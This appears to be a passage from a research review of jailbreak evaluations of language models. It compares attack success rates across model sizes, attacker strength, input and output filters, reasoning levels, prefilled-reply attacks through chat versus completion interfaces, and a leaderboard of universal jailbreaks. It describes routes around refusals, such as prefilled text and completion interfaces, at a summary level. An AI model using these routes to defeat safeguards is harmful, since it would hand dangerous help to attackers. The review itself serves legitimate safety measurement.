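| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 24.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% | 15.3% |

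The last column shows Pal's stress test, which assumes the judge wrongly counted every unclear reply as a success. This is the harshest possible correction, but a smaller one is reasonable because the judge agreed with a human reviewer least often on the models with the highest attack success rates.

With the full correction, the three Qwen models no longer improve steadily with size. The 0.5B and 7B models are practically equal, and all the improvement comes between 7B and 72B. The Llama results are similar. But the small and large models were also tested under different conditions. Pal ran the small ones locally, compressed to four bits per weight, and reached the large ones through an online service, where the provider may have added its own filters. The 70B Llama model also belongs to a different release from the two small ones. Size probably still explains part of such a large gap, but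 finding out how much would require running the same model both ways.

Pal's results also show why percentage points can exaggerate the effect of size. Jailbreaks added 59 points to the rate of the smallest Qwen model and only 11 to that of the largest, but the smallest started from a higher rate. Pal therefore compared odds:

odds = ASR / (1 − ASR)

Jailbreaks raised the odds of an unsafe answer about 18-fold for the smallest model, from 0.13 to 2.4, and about 8-fold for the largest, from 0.018 to 0.14. Across all 12 models, the increase was between 6-fold and 18-fold, and the models ranked in almost the same order on plain requests as on jailbreaks. In same-family pairs of reasoning and standard models, by contrast, the reasoning version could do worse on plain requests but better against jailbreaks.

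Differences between developers can outweigh differences in size. In Pal's test, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a jailbreak ASR of 25.4%, compared with 41.0% for Mixtral-8x7B, an older model with 47 billion parameters. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a similar result, with an ASR of 30.8% for the 3B Llama 3.2 and 62.0% for a 7B Mistral model.

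### Conflicting results for Gemma

In the survey, Gemma was the only family in which the larger model was safer. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) found the reverse over a wider range of Gemma sizes. On new harmful prompts generated from records of real AI incidents, the share of safe responses fell from 93.8% for the 1B Gemma 3 model to 85.5% for the 27B model. On an older, fixed set of tests, the two models scored 93.3% and 92.2%, but most models already do well on those tests, which leaves little room for a difference.

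Both results could be right, because the survey included only the 12B and 27B models. If resistance falls as models grow to 12B and then partly recovers, the survey's results would show only the recovery. *JailBound* (2026) reports this kind of pattern, with the 12B Gemma model more vulnerable than both the smaller and the larger Gemma models.

The 1B model's good score is harder to reconcile with *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026). There, attacks worked 63% of the time on the 1B Gemma 3 model and never on the 4B one. They worked 71% of the time on Qwen3-1.7B and never on Qwen3-4B. The paper used only 94 questions, but sampling error can't explain gaps this large. Different prompts and scoring can apparently make the same small model look very safe or very weak.

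### The strength of the attacker

The result of an automated attack depends on both the target model and the model that writes the prompts. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and allowed up to 25 attempts per request.

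Stronger attackers succeeded more often, and stronger targets resisted better. For each target, the team fitted a line relating attack success to the gap in capability:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The numbers in the last line are medians over most of the targets. For an attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the strongest one in the study, the formula gives an ASR of 68% against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one with the same score as the attacker, and 9% against one that scores 80%. A larger target can therefore look safe because the tester's attacker is too weak, and it may become easier to break when better attackers are available.

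Young's results partly fit this. He used the 671B-parameter DeepSeek V3.1 to write the attacks and found no significant relation between model size and ASR across ten large models (correlation −0.12, p = 0.74). The attacks succeeded on all 100 requests against both the 12B Gemma 3 and the 675B Mistral Large 3. We can't tell which model is more resistant from an attack that works almost every time.

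Capability doesn't fully explain resistance either. Four early Llama models resisted jailbreaks much better than their test scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect the reason is unusually heavy safety training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

The curve the team fitted to Qwen2.5, a family of standard models, closely predicted ASR for commercial reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. In that comparison, general capability was enough to account for the reasoning models' resistance. But reasoning also raises MMLU-Pro scores, so this measure of capability may already include some of reasoning's effect. The Qwen2.5 curve was also the best match among the curves for several families, and a different family's curve would have made the reasoning models look more or less resistant than expected.

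### Small models that only look safe

A rough formula captures Maple and colleagues' point that weak models may misread encoded requests and so look safe:

ASR = share understood × share of those answered harmfully

Suppose a small model understands 10% of a set of encoded requests and answers 80% of those harmfully, while a large one understands 90% and answers 20% of those harmfully. Their ASRs are 8% and 18%. The small model looks safer, although it is four times as likely to comply with a request it understands. Testers can check for this by encoding harmless requests in the same way and measuring how many each model answers correctly.

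*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) tested 63 small models and found almost no correlation between size and average attack success rate (0.11). Larger models were more vulnerable to two attacks written in meaningful language, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.50. The paper attributes this to larger models understanding the prompts better. Larger models were sometimes less vulnerable to direct requests. In one family, these succeeded about four times as often against a 1.6B model as against the 12B model.

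The models distilled from R1 may show a similar split. Larger ones were safer on Gao and colleagues' plain requests, but in tests by Xiaodong Wu and colleagues, cited by Pal, an adversarial suffix worked on about 33% of requests at 1.5B and 55% at 32B. Such suffixes are often meaningless text, so better understanding is a less obvious explanation for this increase. The different starting models could also explain it.

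A model can also look safe because it fails to respond. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* gives Phi-3 3.8B and Mistral 7B a perfect score, but both often returned nothing. The paper interprets the empty replies as a safety mechanism, but they could also have been technical faults. Testing the models on harmless questions would have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

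When a large model fails, its answer is likely to be more useful to an attacker than a small model's, which is most concerning for frontier models. Deniz and colleagues read responses from a separate set of attacks and found that the larger Gemma model tended to add an ethical warning and then provide the harmful content in full. In their factual test, the 27B model avoided false answers 85.6% of the time, compared with 46.4% for the 1B model. The small model's harmful instructions would probably contain more mistakes too, though the team didn't test this.

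Gao and colleagues' scores also suggest that larger models resist better, but less clearly. In the R1 series, the harm score for answers fell from 67.6 at 1.5B to 22.9 at 671B, while the score for how easily someone could act on them stayed between 52 and 58. The larger models may have given fewer but more practical harmful answers. But the second score doesn't account for ethics, so practical advice on a safe alternative would also raise it.

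### Whether the effect of thinking depends on size

Other tests of Qwen3 don't reproduce Gao and colleagues' finding that thinking helps only the mid-sized models. Latif and colleagues found that thinking reduced safety less at 8B than at 1.7B, but Mao and colleagues found the largest reduction at 32B. All three studies that included the 0.6B model found that thinking made it less safe. Above that size, the results differ on whether thinking helps or hurts.

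The developer seems to matter more than size. In the survey, thinking made some hybrid models more resistant to jailbreaks and others less resistant. The first group ranged from 20B to 120B parameters and the second from 7B to 235B, so size doesn't separate them, but no developer has models in both groups.

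## Tests of deployed frontier models

Nearly all the leading commercial models in 2026 are reasoning models, so customers rarely have to choose between a reasoning model and a standard one. They are also choosing between products, because companies that sell access to a model usually add filters. These can block a harmful request before it reaches the model or a harmful answer before it reaches the user. A refusal may therefore have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

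Deployed frontier models differed greatly in how well they resisted jailbreaks in tests. Hundreds of attacks succeeded against two leading reasoning models, while none succeeded against others. Reasoning alone is not enough to protect a deployed model, but the published tests can't measure how much it helps.

### Filters around the model

When it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic described the model's filters as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, customers can choose whether Fable 5 refuses a flagged prompt or passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A tester who sends Fable 5 a harmful request may therefore be measuring a filter or Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5 itself.

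Three rates determine how often a harmful answer reaches the user:

harmful answers delivered = share of requests passing the input filter × share of those answered harmfully × share of those answers passing the output filter

Suppose one product's model answers 20% of harmful requests, but its filters block 95% of those answers, so the product's attack success rate (ASR) is 1%. Another product has no filters, and its model answers 2% of harmful requests, so its ASR is 2%. The first product looks twice as safe, although its model is ten times as likely to comply.

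### The AI Security Leaderboard

The most informative comparison of commercial products is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI. In the weeks of June 29 and July 13, 2026, it tested seven models, all with reasoning: Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 and 4.3.

The team prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. It also collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. Each attack then went through up to three stages, separately for each model and field:

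1. The team tried the attack on 8 requests and kept it if it worked on at least 4.
2. It tried the surviving attacks on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. It tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

A response counted as a success only if three automated graders all passed it. They checked whether it complied, whether it was relevant to the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained.

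| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

The team found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

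These zeros are strong evidence of better protection, but they don't rule out a universal jailbreak. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks is probably below about 0.3%. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so even 0.3% would be more than 300,000 working attacks. The team also didn't test attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and such attacks can be more effective against well-protected products.

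On 600 responses with human labels, the automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If those errors were spread evenly, a measured success rate of 75% would correspond to a true rate of about 98%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. Grading errors are less likely to explain the good results for Claude and GPT, because human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in a random sample of 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

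### Requests blocked before the model answers

Timm and colleagues also sent the requests without a jailbreak and recorded how often the company's system rejected them before the model generated anything. These are the averages over the two sets of requests in each field:

| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
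| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Fable 5's filters blocked every plain request, so these results don't measure whether the model itself would have refused. Some jailbroken requests may have reached the model, but the published results don't report them separately.

The results for Gemini and Grok suggest that the filters matter a great deal. Random search found universal jailbreaks for both models in every field except biology, where their systems blocked most plain requests. But both companies may also have trained their models more heavily to refuse biological requests. A partial filter may not help much. Grok's system blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, yet finding a universal jailbreak for it took the least effort in chemistry.

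GPT-5.6 Sol provides the best evidence of protection beyond input filters. OpenAI's input filters rarely blocked plain requests about chemistry or explosives, yet no attack was universal in either field. The model's own refusals may explain this, but so could a filter on its answers.

Failure to recognize harm doesn't seem to explain Grok's results. When the team asked each model to classify the requests, Grok 4.5 labelled 359 of the 360 harmful, if refusals and system blocks are counted as harmful labels. It still answered many of them when they came inside a jailbreak.

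### Reasoning levels on the leaderboard

Timm and colleagues state that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak, because extra thinking gives the model more room to notice an attack and gives a system monitoring the trace more chance to flag it. They present no data for this claim, and their experiment couldn't have tested it because they didn't compare any model's results on the same attacks at two reasoning levels. Zaremba and colleagues found such an effect for known jailbreaks of OpenAI's early reasoning models, but studies of other models and attacks have had mixed results.

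The models also ran at different levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro and both Grok models used their highest available level, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 used their second-highest. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium in the first stage, and the team planned to test any surviving attacks at high.

If more reasoning protects models, this arrangement put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, but they still did better. If more reasoning makes some attacks work better, the first stage could have discarded attacks that would have succeeded at the high reasoning level. That probably wouldn't change the ranking, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ran at higher reasoning levels throughout and also yielded no universal jailbreaks.

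For the two developers whose models were most vulnerable, the tests therefore used as much reasoning as the models' settings allowed, so something more than a reasoning trace must have protected the Claude and GPT models.

### Negative gaps in the MLCommons benchmark

Maple and colleagues tested open-weight models rather than finished products, so company filters are less likely to explain their results. They selected 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, and sent them to eight models both plainly and inside jailbreaks. They left one attack out of the results because the judge couldn't handle it, which left 11. For each model they calculated a resilience gap:

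resilience gap = unsafe rate under attack − unsafe rate on plain requests

Across all eight models, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The largest increases were in categories that models usually refuse when asked plainly, because there were more refusals to lose. The rate rose from 1.56% (3 of 192 responses) to 16.67% for violent crimes, and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons.

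The three small models had an average gap of about 21 points. If the overall average counts each model equally, the five large ones must have averaged about −0.5 points, so nearly all of the overall increase came from the small models. The small group includes Qwen2.5-7B, a standard model, and the large group includes GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model with a gap of 3.3 points. The effects of size, age and reasoning are therefore hard to separate, and the published results aren't split by thinking mode. The gap for Qwen2.5-7B may be too high, because the team used the same model to generate one of the attacks.

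Three large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain form. For example, a model that answered 12% of plain requests unsafely and 8% of jailbroken ones would have a gap of −4 percentage points.

A negative gap doesn't mean that jailbreaks make a model safe, and there are several ways it could arise:

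- The model may recognize the form of a jailbreak and refuse because of it. It might then also refuse a harmless request written in the same form.
- The model may misunderstand a disguised request and give a harmless answer.
- The judge may fail to understand a disguised answer and wrongly mark it safe.

The choice of requests also makes negative gaps more likely. The team kept only requests that had drawn unsafe responses from at least two of 12 models in an earlier test, so the rate on plain requests had room to fall. A negative gap of a point or two could also easily be noise, because with 264 plain requests, a measured rate of 11% has a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 15%.

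Maple and colleagues say their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Testing harmless requests in the same disguises would help, as it would for small models that misread encoded requests. A model that refused the harmless requests would probably be reacting to the disguise.

### Commercial models and their interfaces

Besides their 32 open models, Li and colleagues tested commercial models on AdvBench and the harmful part of XSTest. They sent each request plainly and then with encouraging text prefilled in the model's turn. These are the attack success rates on AdvBench:

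| Model | Plain request | With text in the model's turn |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, text-completion interface | 40.58% | 93.46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat interface | 1.73% | 59.62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77% | 83.85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.54% | 75.77% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.50% | 7.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.92% | 3.46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.73% | 1.15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.19% | 0.19% |

GPT-4o-mini, a standard model from 2024, resisted the added text about as well as GPT-5.2. It failed on 6 of 520 requests and GPT-5.2 failed on 1, a difference that chance could explain. Gemini 3 Pro did far worse than either, although Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the Gemini 3 series as reasoning models. In this test, the developer mattered more than whether the model reasons.

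The interface a developer provides may affect safety as much as the model does. Without any jailbreak, DeepSeek V3.2 responded unsafely to 1.73% of requests through its chat interface but 40.58% through its completion interface, which fills in missing text. The completion interface may bypass the chat format in which the model learned to refuse, so a test through one interface can be a poor guide to safety in the other.

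Differences between interfaces also make it harder to compare companies. Anthropic's interface let users write the opening of Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply, so Claude's rate of 3.46% is fairly good evidence that the model, or a filter around it, resisted the attack. The team sent the GPT models the same message structure through an ordinary chat interface, which may have treated the added text as an earlier, finished message instead of an opening to continue. If so, the GPT models faced a weaker attack. A separate safety system helped protect Grok 4.1 Fast by returning errors for some requests.

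The results for plain requests are closer to the real risk for people who use only a company's chat website. The risk may be higher for businesses that build on the programming interface. A company can reduce this risk without retraining the model, by removing the feature or checking the supplied text. Testers should therefore name the interface as well as the model, and compare models through interfaces that give an attacker the same control.

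### Results from the developers

OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, a reasoning model, compared it with GPT-4o, a standard model, and found that o1 resisted jailbreaks much better. Newer cards mostly compare one reasoning model with another. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, from September 2026, for example, compares Astra with GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The jailbreak tests in that card are useful because OpenAI ran them on the model alone, without the filters it uses in its products. One test used a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models that OpenAI had told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The older models' lower scores therefore partly reflect how OpenAI chose the prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model whose output OpenAI had not used in training, so they help check whether Astra learned more than a particular attacker's style.

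A second test used attackers that adapt over a conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts an attacker is allowed. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessors on both tests. One of those predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol, also reasons, so Astra's improvement over it can't come from adding reasoning.

The card also says that reasoning helps OpenAI's models resist attempts to bypass safety rules. Its jailbreak section doesn't test this claim, because it doesn't break down results by thinking mode or reasoning effort.

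OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) names two versions of GPT-5.2, Instant and Thinking. *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*, by Promptfoo, a company that makes AI testing tools, concludes that adjustable reasoning doesn't fix the model's weakness to prompt injection. Plushcap's summary of the assessment reports that attacks over several turns raised the success rate from 4.3% to 78.5%, and that turning on reasoning improved resistance only marginally. The test is weak evidence because it took only about 30 minutes.

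Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has classifiers added, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of their system card. Running the same jailbreaks on both would show how much the classifiers contribute. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it did better with the safety instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website. A test of the model alone would miss the effect of these instructions. Anthropic's published comparisons with thinking on and off for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview measured prompt injection rather than jailbreaks.

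Developers' own results can also be much better than outside results. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports violation rates of 1% to 2% when users tried jailbreaks and 0% when the jailbreak was in the system prompt. FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and 4.5. Both results may be accurate, since the versions and attacks differ. But a low violation rate on jailbreaks the developer chose is not good evidence that new combinations will fail.

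### What a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak can make a model less capable as well as less safe. The model may have to decode a cipher or follow complicated instructions while it works on the request. If this ruined its answers, a successful jailbreak would matter less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the loss at Anthropic by applying 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice science questions. They calculated

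relative loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

A model whose accuracy fell from 60% to 40% would have lost a third of its performance.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 33.1% (20.4 percentage points) for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, but by only 7.7% (7.1 points) for Claude Opus 4.6 thinking at maximum effort. One reason for the difference is that stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones can't. The jailbreak that best evaded Anthropic's filters reduced Opus 4.6's performance by just 2%.

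Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that require more reasoning. Across all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, the test that depended most on reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly required recall. In a preliminary experiment on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% of its performance on average under a subset of the jailbreaks. The small losses on multiple-choice questions may therefore understate how hard it is to use a jailbroken model for a long project.

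If a jailbreak has the same attack success rate (ASR) on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the attacker still gets much better answers from Opus. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of frontier models not rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers meaningfully worse.
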